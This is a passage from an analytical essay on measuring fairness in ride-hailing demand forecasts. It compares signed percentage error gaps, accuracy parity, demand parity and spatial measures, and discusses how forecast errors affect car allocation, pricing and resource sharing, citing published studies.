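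The half-hour results don't prove that small counts were the cause, because Zheng and colleagues retrained the networks on the half-hour data, so the forecasts changed along with the intervals. Half-hour counts are also noisier, and the retrained networks may have learned to forecast lower in Black squares.

Adding up the half-hour forecasts in pairs and comparing the sums with the hourly counts would help separate these explanations. If the summed forecasts had an MPE near +0.275 in Black squares, the shorter interval would account for most of the rise. If the MPE stayed near +0.42, the half-hour network would really be forecasting less demand there.

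Until someone does this, gaps measured over half-hours and gaps measured over hours aren't comparable, even for the same city and trips, and neither are gaps for squares of different sizes. Tichy (2023) observes in *Time to Retire the MAPE* that percentage errors have become more of a problem as companies forecast ever smaller quantities. Ride-hailing operators also forecast smaller quantities whenever they make their squares or intervals smaller.

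### Correcting for the level of demand

One remedy is to subtract the score that a correct forecast would have had. Tichy and colleagues recommend calculating this benchmark for any error measure, because a score means little unless one knows what the best possible forecast would have scored. For the MPE, the analyst can treat each forecast as the true mean, calculate the expected MPE from the formula above, and subtract it from the actual PE in each hour with trips. Two groups with correct forecasts and means of 1 and 5 would then both average zero instead of differing by 0.52.

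With Poisson demand, the corrected score always has the right sign on average, but its size can be misleading. For example, if mean demand is 2 and the forecast is 1, the forecast is 50% too low, but the corrected score is only +0.19 (the raw MPE of +0.42 minus the benchmark of +0.23 for a forecast of 1). If demand varies more than it would under a Poisson distribution, the benchmark is wrong, so the analyst should estimate the variation from the data before calculating it.

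Comparing areas with similar demand avoids the need for a benchmark. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bands, for example from 1 to 2 trips and from 2 to 4, and compares the two groups within each band. Tichy and colleagues found that about five bands per tenfold increase in the forecast was a reasonable choice for retail data.

It matters that the bands use the forecast rather than the actual count, because even with correct forecasts, the hours that turned out busiest will mostly look underforecast and the quietest ones overforecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that sorting by outcome is problematic but sorting by forecast is not. You also can't tell from the actual count alone what a sensible forecast would have been. In Tichy's example, selling ten luxury cars in a day would far exceed a small dealer's forecast, but selling ten bottles of orange juice would be a disappointing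 day for a supermarket.

Within each band, Tichy advises comparing the average outcome with the forecast. If forecasts near 2 are followed by an average of 2.5 trips in disadvantaged squares and 2.0 in the others, the model underestimates demand in the disadvantaged squares, and the difference in demand between the groups can't explain the error. These averages must include hours with no trips. To combine the bands into one gap, the analyst should give each band the same weight in both groups. The method fails for bands that contain squares from only one group, which could be a serious limitation if the busiest squares are all downtown.

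Longer intervals also reduce the distortion, but only once the counts are large. A square with 0.5 trips an hour has an expected MPE of +0.56 for a correct hourly forecast, about zero over three hours, and −0.32 over eight. It would take 100 hours, or about four days, to reach a mean of 50 trips and an MPE of −0.02. A four-day forecast doesn't help an operator decide where to send cars this evening, and averaging over four days would hide a shortage that occurs every morning.

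The simplest solution is the pooled percentage error, which is the total error divided by total demand. If the totals are large, a correct forecast has a pooled error close to zero at any level of demand, whether or not demand follows a Poisson distribution. The totals must include hours with no trips. Without those hours, a correct forecast would have a pooled error of +37% in squares that average 1 trip an hour and less than +1% in squares that average 5, so the scores would again differ even though the forecast is unbiased.

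Pooling gives busy squares most of the weight within each group, so it works best alongside the comparison by bands, which shows whether the quieter squares have a different bias. Both methods need only the forecasts and counts a study already has. For Chicago, comparing the two groups' pooled errors would show how much of the race gap remains when quiet hours no longer distort it.

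## Comparison with accuracy measures and parity measures

Differences in demand between areas also affect other fairness measures, and two measures of the same forecast can show different groups as worse off. Take two areas with 1,000 residents each. In one hour, 4 trips start in the disadvantaged area, where the forecast was 3, and 40 start in the advantaged area, where the forecast was 42.

| Measure | Disadvantaged area | Advantaged area | Difference |
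|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 trip | 2 trips | −1 trip |
| MAPE | 25% | 5% | +20 points |
| Average signed error | +1 trip | −2 trips | +3 trips |
| MPE | +25% | −5% | +30 points |
| Forecast trips per 1,000 residents | 3 | 42 | −39 |

The disadvantaged area has the lower MAE, even though the forecast missed a quarter of its trips and overestimated the other area's demand by two trips. Its MAPE is five times the other area's, but would be the same if the forecast had been 5 instead of 3. Only the signed measures show where the forecast was too low. The last row doesn't use recorded demand, so it can't show whether either forecast was right.

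MAE was just as misleading in Chicago. Zheng and colleagues found that, without the fairness penalty, Conv-LSTM's forecasts averaged 27.5% below demand in Black squares, yet its hourly MAE was much lower there (1.67 trips) than elsewhere (9.37). A low MAE is easy to achieve where few trips start. In a square that averages 1.5 trips an hour, forecasting zero every time gives an MAE of 1.5.

If the two MAEs cover every square and hour, the 73 Black squares contributed about 11% of the city's total absolute error, although they made up 42% of the squares. Halving every error in those squares would lower the citywide MAE by less than 6%. A developer could get the same improvement by cutting the errors in the other squares by 6.4%, which is probably easier.

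### Equal accuracy in both groups

Accuracy parity requires errors to have the same average size in both groups, regardless of direction. Zhang, Ke and Zhao (2023) define fairness this way for ride-hailing forecasts in *Travel Demand Forecasting*. They use absolute percentage errors because they expect richer communities to take more of these trips and don't want that difference to affect the comparison. Their accuracy gap is the disadvantaged group's MAPE minus the advantaged group's.

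They tested seven models on census tracts in Chicago and Austin and sorted the tracts by four traits. Depending on the trait, the advantaged tracts had more white residents, more graduates, more people aged 18 to 44 or fewer low-income households. The table gives the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, for the two most accurate models.

| City and model | Race | Education | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
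| Chicago, STGCN | +9.7 | +21.4 | +24.5 | +8.2 |
| Chicago, Conv-LSTM | +9.0 | +13.1 | +14.7 | +9.4 |
| Austin, STGCN | +1.2 | +10.9 | +11.6 | −1.0 |
| Austin, Conv-LSTM | −0.4 | +5.3 | +4.6 | +0.9 |

Small counts may explain part of these gaps. If demand follows a Poisson distribution and every forecast equals the true mean, the MAPE, excluding hours with no trips, is about 56% in an area that averages 4 trips and 13% in one that averages 40. Even these forecasts would miss accuracy parity by 43 percentage points. MAE favors quiet areas, but dividing the error by demand puts them at a disadvantage.

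To shrink the gaps, Zhang and colleagues penalise any correlation between accuracy and the traits. In each interval, they measure how well a linear regression on all four traits together would predict the tracts' absolute percentage errors. The result, the multiple correlation coefficient R, is 0 if the traits have no linear relationship with the errors and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The training objective is

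Total loss = (1 − λ) × mean squared error + λ × R

A single penalty therefore covers several traits, and the developer doesn't have to choose a weight for each. In Chicago, most models lost little accuracy. The root mean squared error improved by 1.3% for STGCN and worsened by 5.1% for Conv-LSTM, with the other models in between. For a simple linear regression model, the correlation between percentage errors and the white share of residents shrank from −0.048 to −0.013.

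This penalty can't detect a difference in direction. If the forecasts in the two-area example were 3 and 50, both would be wrong by 25% and accuracy parity would hold exactly. But the first is too low and the second too high, so the MPE gap is +0.50.

The MPE gap can also be zero when accuracy differs between areas. Suppose the disadvantaged area has 4 trips in each of two hours, with forecasts of 1 and 7, while every forecast for the advantaged area is exact. The percentage errors of +75% and −75% cancel, so the MPE gap is zero, but the MAPE is 75% in the disadvantaged area and zero in the advantaged one. Residents of the disadvantaged area have reason to complain about these forecasts if they can't count on finding a car.

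Small errors limit the MPE gap between two groups. A group's MPE can't be further from zero than its MAPE, so the gap can't exceed the sum of the two groups' MAPEs. The gap is at most 10 percentage points if both MAPEs are 5%, but it can be as large as 80 if both are 40%.

Accuracy parity is a more natural choice than signed mean percentage error when a prediction is either right or wrong. *Mind the Gaps* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) audited a model that predicts where people will go next, using phone location data from 4.9 million users in Texas. The model listed 20 places for each user, and a prediction counted as correct if the user visited at least one of them in the following week. It was correct for 39.0% of white users, 35.5% of Hispanic users, 34.6% of Asian users and 33.5% of Black users. A wrong list of places is neither too high nor too low, so the error has no sign.

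The phone data didn't include race. Kumar and colleagues estimated it from the racial make-up of each user's home ZIP code area in the census, and assumed that the model was equally accurate for everyone in an area. When they used whole counties instead, the difference between white and Black users shrank from 5.5 to 3.2 points. Larger areas hide part of the difference, so even the ZIP code figure may be too small. Kumar and colleagues summed the differences between all pairs of groups and called the result "total demographic parity violations". The name is confusing because demographic parity normally compares predictions, not their accuracy.

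### Equal forecasts per resident

Demand parity compares the predictions themselves, requiring the forecast number of trips per resident to be equal in both groups. Yan and Howe (2020) proposed it for bike-share and ride-hailing in *Fairness-Aware Demand Prediction for New Mobility*, along with a neural network called FairST. They argued that low ridership in poor, Black neighbourhoods doesn't necessarily mean low demand, and that people in different groups should receive equal amounts of service.

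Their region-based fairness gap gives each area the label of one group. With the disadvantaged group first, it is

Region-based gap = (forecast trips in disadvantaged areas ÷ their share of the city's population) − (forecast trips in advantaged areas ÷ their share of the city's population)

In the two-area example, each area has half the population, so the gap is 3 ÷ 0.5 − 42 ÷ 0.5 = −78. The whole city would make 6 trips an hour at the rate forecast for the disadvantaged area and 84 at the rate forecast for the other area.

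The individual-based fairness gap weights areas by their residents instead. If 80% of people in the first area and 20% in the second are disadvantaged, the gap shrinks to −46.8, because a fifth of the second area's 42 forecast trips count towards the disadvantaged group. The calculation assumes that everyone in an area travels equally often, which is doubtful if poorer residents can't afford the fare.

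Yan and Howe used each gap as a fairness penalty for dockless bike trips in Seattle and ride-hailing trips in Austin. They subtract in the opposite order, so the table reverses their signs. A negative gap means fewer trips per resident in areas with a smaller share of white residents.

| Data and penalty | MAE | Region-based gap | Individual-based gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, recorded trips | | −112.6 | −39.0 |
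| Seattle, no penalty | 0.38 | −83.1 | −25.1 |
| Seattle, region-based penalty | 0.40 | −10.6 | −3.4 |
| Austin, recorded trips | | −80.1 | −59.7 |
| Austin, no penalty | 0.47 | −76.3 | −54.3 |
| Austin, region-based penalty | 0.52 | −0.4 | −32.4 |
| Austin, individual-based penalty | 0.52 | +27.4 | −9.5 |

The penalties nearly closed the targeted gaps in Seattle and the region-based gap in Austin. MAE rose by about 5% in Seattle and 11% in Austin. In the last row, which group has the higher forecast per resident depends on the version of demand parity used, although both versions describe the same forecasts.

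Comparing the forecast gap with the recorded gap shows how forecast errors differ between areas, which neither gap shows alone. In Seattle, FairST's forecast gap was smaller than the recorded one even without a penalty, so relative to population it was already underestimating demand more in the whiter areas. The penalty increased that difference. An LSTM network, which learns each square's pattern separately, had a region-based gap of −281, far wider than the recorded −113, so its errors relative to population shifted forecast demand toward the whiter areas.

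*FairDRL-ST* (2025) and *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (2026) still use both gaps. *FairDRL-ST* leaves the gaps out of the training objective, on the ground that penalising them directly can overcompensate and make forecasts worse. Its network is instead trained to separate information about residents' traits from everything else in the data. For taxis, its forecasts had a region-based gap of −24.5, compared with −114.8 in the recorded trips.

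However, the study's comparison with rival methods isn't reliable. It lists eight gaps for four of the rivals on the New York taxi data. Seven of them match, to two decimal places, gaps that Yan and Howe published for Seattle bikes, sometimes for a different method.

### Why demand parity conflicts with a zero MPE gap

When recorded demand per resident differs between two areas, no forecast above zero can give them both demand parity and a zero MPE gap. In the example, the populations are equal, so demand parity requires the same forecast, f, for both areas. The gap is then

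MPE gap = (4 − f) ÷ 4 − (40 − f) ÷ 40 = −0.225 × f

This is zero only if f is zero. A forecast of 22 for each area keeps the total at 44 trips and gives a gap of −4.95.

The same reasoning applies to any two areas. Let D and A be their recorded trips per resident. A zero MPE gap means that both forecasts are the same multiple, r, of recorded demand. Demand parity then requires r × D = r × A, which is true only if D equals A or r is zero.

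With several areas in each group, both conditions can hold, but only if percentage errors differ within a group. Suppose each group has two areas, and all four areas have equal populations. The disadvantaged areas have 1 and 10 trips, with forecasts of 0 and 20. The advantaged areas have 10 trips each, with exact forecasts. Each group has 20 forecast trips and an MPE of zero, but the model misses all the demand in one disadvantaged area and doubles it in the other. If the analyst compares pooled percentage errors instead, both conditions cannot hold in this example, because each group's total forecast must be the same multiple of its total demand, and the groups' total demands differ.

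The table compares three forecasts for the original two areas. Where a cell has two figures, the disadvantaged area comes first.

| Measure | Forecast 3 and 42 | Forecast 4 and 40 (exact) | Forecast 22 and 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 18, 18 |
| MAPE | 25%, 5% | 0%, 0% | 450%, 45% |
| MPE gap | +0.30 | 0 | −4.95 |
| Region-based gap | −78 | −72 | 0 |

The exact forecast is almost as unfair as the biased one when measured by demand parity. The equal forecasts satisfy demand parity and have equal MAEs, although one is more than five times actual demand and the other is 45% too low.

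Žliobaitė (2015), in a survey of discrimination measures, makes the best case against relying on errors alone. If the recorded data are discriminatory, a model that reproduces them perfectly has no errors, so comparing errors reveals no problem. On the same data, a model that predicts the same value for everyone treats everyone equally, but its errors differ between groups and make it appear discriminatory. Anyone who thinks poor service has kept recorded trips low in the disadvantaged area will therefore find the exact forecast in the table unfair, even though it has no errors.

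The argument for the MPE gap is based on what the operator would do with each forecast. If the operator sends cars according to the forecast of 22 for each area, the disadvantaged area gets 22 cars for 4 passengers, while 18 of the 40 passengers in the other area get no car. The exact forecast already provided enough cars for the 4 passengers, so the extra cars help the disadvantaged area only if more people there start to ask for rides. Population is also a poor guide to how many trips an area should have. Hardly anyone lives at an airport, but many trips start there.

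Medical spending is an even clearer example of why equal forecasts aren't always fair. In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose (2019) reject equal forecasts because groups whose costs aren't fully covered by insurers' payments often have much higher costs than other people. They consider equal predictions unfair to both groups.

The disagreement is about why recorded demand differs. Sick people cost more because they need more care, and a forecast should include that extra cost. A neighbourhood may take few ride-hailing trips because most residents own cars, or because drivers rarely come, and only the second reason supports demand parity. Trip counts alone can't distinguish between the two reasons. Demand parity is perhaps better understood as a rule for allocating cars, since a forecast changed to satisfy it no longer estimates the trips an operator will record.

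### How errors vary across the map

Other measures describe how evenly errors are spread over all areas. The simplest is the variance of the percentage errors, which Guo and colleagues used for Manhattan. In the two-area example, the PEs of +25% and −5% are each 15 points from their average, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. For any division of the areas into two groups,

Variance of PE = p × (1 − p) × MPE gap² + average variance within the groups

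where p is the share of areas in the disadvantaged group, and the average counts every area equally. A low variance therefore limits the gap for every possible trait, including ones nobody thought to test. With groups of equal size, the MPE gap can't exceed twice the standard deviation. But a variance of zero doesn't mean that forecasts are good, because it also occurs when every forecast is half of actual demand.

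Zhuang and colleagues used the generalized entropy index, which comes from research on economic inequality. Errors can be negative but incomes in such an index can't, so they first add a constant, m, that makes every error zero or positive. With the setting they chose, the index is

Generalized entropy index = ½ × variance of the errors ÷ (average error + m)²

The result depends heavily on m. The two areas have errors of +1 and −2 trips, with a variance of 2.25. The index is 0.5 if m is 2 and about 0.01 if m is 10. Lower forecasts can also improve the index. If m stays at 2 and both forecasts drop by two trips, the index falls from 0.5 to 0.09, although the errors are as far apart as before and the disadvantaged area is now three trips short. Reporting the variance itself would be safer.

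A correlation between errors and a demographic trait doesn't measure how large the errors are. Dividing every error by 100 leaves the correlation unchanged, even if the errors become too small to notice.

Moran's I shows whether neighbouring areas have similar errors. To calculate it, the analyst subtracts the average error from each area's error, multiplies the results for each pair of neighbours, averages the products and divides by the variance. In the invented example below, four areas lie in a row, and areas 1 and 3 are disadvantaged.

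| Pattern | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Difference in average error | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Alternating | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +4 | −1 |

Zhuang and colleagues treat a lower Moran's I as better. By that standard, the alternating pattern is ideal, but its forecasts are two trips too low in both disadvantaged areas and two trips too high in the other two. The clustered pattern scores worse, although its average error is the same for both groups. Moran's I is therefore much less useful in a mixed city than in a segregated one.

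Across 12 experiments in Chicago, Zhuang and colleagues' method lowered the entropy index by 18% on average and Moran's I by 80%. The 80% figure is partly an artefact, because it counts a fall from 0.182 to −0.135 as a reduction of 174%. In some experiments, the measures moved in opposite directions. Adding a penalty on Moran's I to a network called DSTAGNN roughly doubled the entropy index, from 1.38 to 2.86, but lowered the index of correlation with race from 0.31 to 0.28. Zhuang and colleagues found it hard for one model to reduce clustering and variance and also balance over- and underestimates.

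### Signed errors compared between groups

The MPE gap belongs to an older family of measures that compare average signed errors between groups. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) constrained linear regressions to give groups either equal average predictions, which is close to demand parity, or equal average errors. They tested the methods on crime prediction, among other tasks.

Žliobaitė turned the second constraint into a measure:

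Mean residual difference = average of (actual − forecast) in the disadvantaged group − average of (actual − forecast) in the advantaged group

"Residual" is another name for this kind of error. Apart from the two-step averaging over hours, the MPE gap is the mean residual difference with each error divided by actual demand. Dividing by demand can reverse the sign of the difference. If the forecasts in the two-area example were 3 and 36, the errors would be +1 and +4 trips, so the mean residual difference would be −3, but the percentage errors would be +25% and +10%, so the MPE gap would be +0.15.

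The mean residual difference has an advantage where demand is low, because it includes hours with no trips and because a correct forecast has an average residual of zero at any level of demand. An analyst who finds an MPE gap but no difference in mean residuals should therefore check whether small counts explain the gap.

Zink and Rose compared signed errors in a setting where a low forecast has a direct cost. US regulators use forecasts of medical spending to adjust payments to health insurers. If the forecast is too low for some group, insurers lose money on its members and have a reason to design plans that don't attract them. Zink and Rose took a sample of 100,000 people and predicted their spending in 2016 from their age, sex and diagnoses in 2015. An ordinary regression gave these results, with signs reversed to match the convention used here:

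| | People with a mental health or substance use disorder | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending | $11,520 | $5,880 |
| Average error | +$1,872 | −$293 |
| Total forecast ÷ total spending | 0.837 | 1.050 |
| Pooled percentage error | +16.3% | −5.0% |

The mean residual difference is $2,165, and the gap in pooled percentage error is about 21 points. The third row, which health economists call the predictive ratio, equals 1 minus the pooled percentage error, so the two fields use nearly the same measure under different names.

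When Zink and Rose constrained the regression so that forecasts for the first group matched its average spending, the underestimate fell to $46. The share of variation in spending that the formula explained fell from 12.9% to 12.4%. As in Chicago, removing most of a group's bias reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

Penalising the difference between the groups left an underestimate of $1,208 at the best weight tested, while penalising the first group's own underestimate left only $232. But the second penalty keeps falling when forecasts rise above actual spending, so it rewards overpayment. Tripling its weight led to large overpayments and cut the explained variation to 9%. A penalty on the squared or absolute MPE gap doesn't have this flaw, because it rises again once the gap changes sign.

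### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| MAE by group | Errors that are large in trips | Their direction, and errors that are large only relative to demand |
| MAPE by group (accuracy parity) | Errors that are large relative to demand | Their direction, and errors in hours with no trips |
| MPE gap | Forecasts that are lower relative to demand in one group | Errors that cancel, shortfalls that both groups share, and errors in hours with no trips |
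| Mean residual difference | A larger average shortfall in trips in one group | Errors that cancel, and large relative errors in quiet areas |
| Pooled percentage error by group | The net share of a group's total demand that the forecast missed | Errors that cancel, and most errors in quiet areas |
| Region-based and individual-based gaps (demand parity) | Unequal forecasts per resident | Whether forecasts match recorded demand |
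| Variance of PE | Uneven percentage errors, whatever the trait | Which areas are short, and errors that all areas share |
| Generalized entropy index | Uneven errors in trips | Which areas are short, and errors that all areas share |
| Correlation of errors with a trait | Errors that rise or fall steadily with the trait | How large the errors are |
| Moran's I | Similar errors in neighbouring areas | Differences between groups that live side by side |

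## Whether a low forecast means less service

A low forecast affects passengers only through the rule the operator uses to decide how many cars to send to an area. Depending on that rule, a forecast that is 30% too low can leave 30% of the area's passengers without a car or have no effect on them.

### Flexible supply and a fixed fleet

If the operator can hire exactly one car for every forecast trip, a forecast of 14 for an area with 20 trips leaves 30% of the passengers without a car, the same figure as the percentage error. Forecasts for other areas don't affect these passengers.

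Now suppose the operator has 100 cars and can't get more. One area has 80 trips and another has 20, each car makes one trip, and the operator divides the cars in proportion to the forecasts.

| Forecasts | Cars in larger area | Cars in smaller area | Passengers without a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exact (80 and 20) | 80 | 20 | none |
| Both 20% low (64 and 16) | 80 | 20 | none |
| Only the smaller area's 30% low (80 and 14) | 85.1 | 14.9 | 25.5% of the smaller area's |
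| Only the larger area's 30% low (56 and 20) | 73.7 | 26.3 | 7.9% of the larger area's |

When both forecasts are 20% low, the allocation doesn't change, because only relative errors matter.

The last two rows show that the same error hurts a small area more. Underestimating demand in the larger area also lowers the total forecast considerably, which offsets part of the drop in that area's share. The smaller area's forecast barely affects the total, so its share falls by almost the full error. If disadvantaged areas tend to have low demand, they are more exposed to mistakes in their own forecasts.

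The effect of a low forecast also depends on the size of the fleet. With 80 cars and the smaller area's forecast 30% too low, 40% of that area's passengers go without a car, compared with 15% in the larger area. With 135 cars, about a third more than the number of trips, every passenger gets one despite the error.

Planners may also choose to divide a fixed supply in proportion to expected demand because they consider it fair. *A Dynamic Inventory Rationing Model for Last-Mile Delivery of Medication* (2026), which concerns Liberia's community health programme, derives this rule for a stock too small to meet expected demand. If the planner cares only about fairness and ignores the cost of running out, every location gets the same fraction of its expected demand. But a location whose demand the planner underestimated will get a smaller fraction of what it actually needs.

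### Why the ratio matters more than the gap

Let r be the ratio of forecast to actual demand in an area, which is 1 minus its percentage error. Under proportional sharing, the area gets

Cars = fleet × (r × actual demand) ÷ total forecast

Dividing both sides by the area's actual demand gives the number of cars per trip:

Cars per trip = fleet × r ÷ total forecast

The fleet and the total forecast are the same for every area, so they cancel when we compare two areas:

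Cars per trip in area 1 ÷ cars per trip in area 2 = r₁ ÷ r₂ = (1 − PE₁) ÷ (1 − PE₂)

The MPE gap subtracts the two percentage errors instead. For the areas with 20 and 80 trips, the same difference of 10 points can mean very different allocations:

| PE, smaller area | PE, larger area | Ratio r₁ ÷ r₂ | Cars in smaller area, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 0% | 0.90 | 18.4 |
| +60% | +50% | 0.80 | 16.7 |
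| +90% | +80% | 0.50 | 11.1 |

The gap is a good approximation when the advantaged area's forecast is about right, because

1 − r₁ ÷ r₂ = (PE₁ − PE₂) ÷ (1 − PE₂)

Conv-LSTM's results in Chicago come close to this case. If every square had its group's average error, the ratio would be 0.70, and 1 minus the ratio would be 0.30, close to the MPE gap of 0.306. Halving every forecast would halve the gap but leave the ratio at 0.70, and a fixed fleet would go to the same places as before.

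In real groups the errors differ from square to square, and a group's share of the fleet depends on its total forecast. The ratio should therefore use the two pooled percentage errors instead of the MPEs.

### Sending more or fewer cars on purpose

So far the operator has aimed for one car per expected trip. The best number may be higher or lower, because demand is uncertain and a missing car may cost more or less than an unneeded one. Inventory theorists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

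Consider whether to send one more car. If demand turns out to exceed the cars already sent, the extra car avoids the cost of a shortage. Otherwise it adds the cost of a surplus. The operator should keep adding cars until the expected saving no longer exceeds the expected cost, which happens when

Chance that the cars are enough = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the operator should send enough cars to meet demand in three hours out of four. If a surplus costs three times as much as a shortage, the operator only needs to meet demand in one hour out of four. The table applies this rule to Poisson demand, rounding up to whole cars.

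| Mean trips per hour | Cars if a surplus costs three times as much | Cars if the costs are equal | Cars if a shortage costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

When surpluses are expensive, the best number of cars is 50% below mean demand in the quietest area and only 10% below it in the busiest. The quietest area therefore gets far fewer cars per trip, even though the operator has the same costs everywhere and knows the distribution of demand perfectly. When shortages are expensive, the quietest area gets more cars per trip than the busiest.

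A developer can train a network to output these quantities directly by penalising low and high forecasts at different rates. An MPE gap calculated from these outputs would partly measure the operator's costs. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a published figure estimates mean demand or already includes a decision about how many cars to send.

The rule also includes only the operator's own costs, such as a lost fare or a wasted drive. It leaves out the harm to someone who misses a ride and is late for a hospital appointment. One remedy is to change what the operator pays. In a model from *Distributionally Fair Bilevel Optimization* (2026), shops order whatever minimises their own expected cost. A wholesaler anticipates their orders and sets its prices to even out unmet demand across communities, within a limit on its own costs. Guo and colleagues give a ride-hailing example, Lyft's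 "Power Zones", where drivers earn a bonus for accepting rides that start in underserved areas. Neither example requires changing the demand forecast.

### Cautious forecasts in a Manhattan simulation

Guo and colleagues also tested how forecasts affect waiting times, using a simulation of Manhattan trips from 26 June 2019. The simulation started with 2,000 cars spread evenly over 63 taxi zones. It matched passengers with cars every 30 seconds and relocated idle cars every five minutes.

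The dispatch rule minimizes a total that includes the distance idle cars drive, the distance to passengers and a large penalty for each passenger left unserved, rather than sharing out cars in proportion to forecasts. It also gives slightly more weight to outlying zones with more poor and minority residents. Relocating a car adds to the total, so lowering every forecast can reduce the number of moves even though the fleet is fixed.

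The forecasts came from STGCN and from SA-STGCN, a version that adds data on race and poverty. Some versions of SA-STGCN had the overestimate penalty described earlier. In the table, mean error is in trips per zone per five minutes, and the spread is the standard deviation of waiting times across zones.

| Forecast | Penalty weight | Mean error | Spread of waits (seconds) | Average wait (seconds) |
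|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | none | −0.05 | 22.52 | 89.83 |
| SA-STGCN | none | +0.20 | 22.13 | 89.75 |
| SA-STGCN | 0.03 | +0.46 | 22.53 | 89.95 |
| SA-STGCN | 0.05 | +0.73 | 21.72 | 89.51 |
| SA-STGCN | 0.09 | +1.21 | 21.78 | 89.58 |
| Actual demand, known in advance | none | 0 | 22.07 | 89.65 |

With a weight of 0.05, forecasts were clearly too low on average, but waits were slightly shorter and more even than with STGCN, whose mean error was almost zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to fewer unnecessary car movements. Suppose two neighbouring zones have 10 cars and 10 passengers each, but the forecasts are 12 passengers for the first and 8 for the second. Moving two cars to the first zone leaves two passengers in the second without a nearby car, while the two extra cars stand idle. With a lower forecast of 10 for the first zone, the cars would have stayed where they were.

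The explanation makes sense, but the simulation supports it only modestly. At a weight of 0.05, relocations per car fell only from 19.40 to 19.36. About half of the improvement in the spread came from switching to SA-STGCN, before any penalty was applied. At a weight of 0.03, the spread was no better than with STGCN, although forecasts were lower.

Guo and colleagues also tested versions with a second penalty, on uneven errors. One version had a spread of 21.06 seconds and an average wait of 89.39 seconds, both better than any result in the table. Its mean error was only +0.14, so better service did not require underestimating demand.

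The differences are also tiny. Going from STGCN to the best result in the table cut the average wait by a third of a second and the spread by 0.8 seconds. Some of this difference could be chance, because the simulation covered only one day and there is no measure of variation between runs. Even a reliable fall in the spread wouldn't show that disadvantaged zones gained.

The dispatch rule mattered at least as much as the penalty. With forecasts trained at a penalty of 0.05, adding the extra weight for outlying zones cut the spread from 22.28 to 21.72 seconds. This change was larger than the one from adding the 0.05 penalty to SA-STGCN.

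### When a low estimate brings more service

In pricing, underestimating a group's demand can even help that group. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) analyse a seller who estimates how demand in two groups falls as the price rises, then charges each group the price that should maximise profit.

Suppose the number of buyers in one group is 1,000 − 100 × price, and the product costs nothing to make. The most profitable price is 5, at which 500 people buy.

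| Seller's estimate of demand | Price charged | Actual buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 − 120 × price (too low) | 4.17 | 583 |
| 1,000 − 100 × price (exact) | 5.00 | 500 |
| 1,000 − 80 × price (too high) | 6.25 | 375 |

The seller who underestimates demand thinks customers are more sensitive to price than they are, and so charges less.

The two wrong estimates have the same squared error, which is a problem for accuracy parity. To equalise errors between groups, the seller has to worsen the estimate for the group whose demand is easier to predict, and can do so by making it too high or too low. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that one of these solutions makes customers better off and the other worse off. Optimisation software may return either. If it picks one at random, customers lose on average, at least until the fairness requirement becomes fairly strict. Signed errors would distinguish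 the two solutions, but here the solution that is better for customers would have the positive error.

Elmachtoub and colleagues also tested a requirement that the same share of each group buy. A seller can enforce this only on estimated demand, because it doesn't know actual demand when it sets prices. In an experiment with 1,000 simulated customers, even the strictest version of the requirement left a gap between the groups' actual demand, because the estimated demand curve differed from the true one.

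The failure isn't always serious. In a case study of vaccine prices based on survey data from 1,151 people in Sweden, the actual gap between low- and high-income people shifted in much the same way as the estimated one. It mattered more where the seller imposed the fairness requirement. Building it into the demand estimate left the total benefit to customers at between 57% and 111% of its original value, depending on how strict the requirement was. Constraining the prices instead kept the benefit within 0.3% of the original. These results favour leaving the forecast alone and applying the fairness requirement to the decision, although a requirement of equal prices helped customers more when the seller built it into the estimate.

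Osei (2026), in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, found a similar failure when dividing a fixed budget. Osei trained a model on US Census data to predict people's income, and required the allocation to give two groups equal average benefit based on those predictions. When benefit was calculated from true incomes, 34% of the original disparity remained in California and 36% in Texas. In simulations, a larger population made the remaining gap less variable but no smaller on average.

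In Osei's simplest example, unlike with the fixed fleet, a low prediction can increase a person's share. Two people share one unit of a resource so that their predicted benefits are equal. If both would benefit equally from the same amount, but the prediction for one is 30% too low, that person gets 59% of the resource to make up for the supposedly smaller benefit. If both predictions are 30% too low, each person gets half, because only relative errors matter, as they do with the fixed fleet.

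Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, describe the same reversal when a model underestimates a disadvantaged group's benefits. A rule that equalises total benefits may then give the group too much. But reducing the underestimate isn't enough if the decision-maker maximises total benefit and the advantaged group contains more of the people who would benefit most. We therefore can't tell who loses from the sign of an error without knowing the allocation rule.

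### Evidence from operating services

Searches in December 2026 found no study that compares an operating service's signed forecast errors in each area with the service that area received. *Encouraging Equitable Bikeshare* (2019) had already noted that nobody knew how moving bikes according to projected demand affects fairness between neighbourhoods.

The closest evidence on forecasts comes from a month-long trial with Yokohama taxi drivers in December 2019. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studied an app that suggested routes with high predicted demand. The app cut the time drivers spent looking for passengers by about 5%, so forecasts can improve service. But drivers turned it on for only 5% of their searches, and 61% of the 520 drivers never used it. The University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025) adds that many less-skilled drivers,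 who had the most to gain, ignored it. Even a badly biased forecast would therefore have had little influence on where most of these taxis went. The trial measured drivers' search time, so it can't show whether any neighbourhood got better service.

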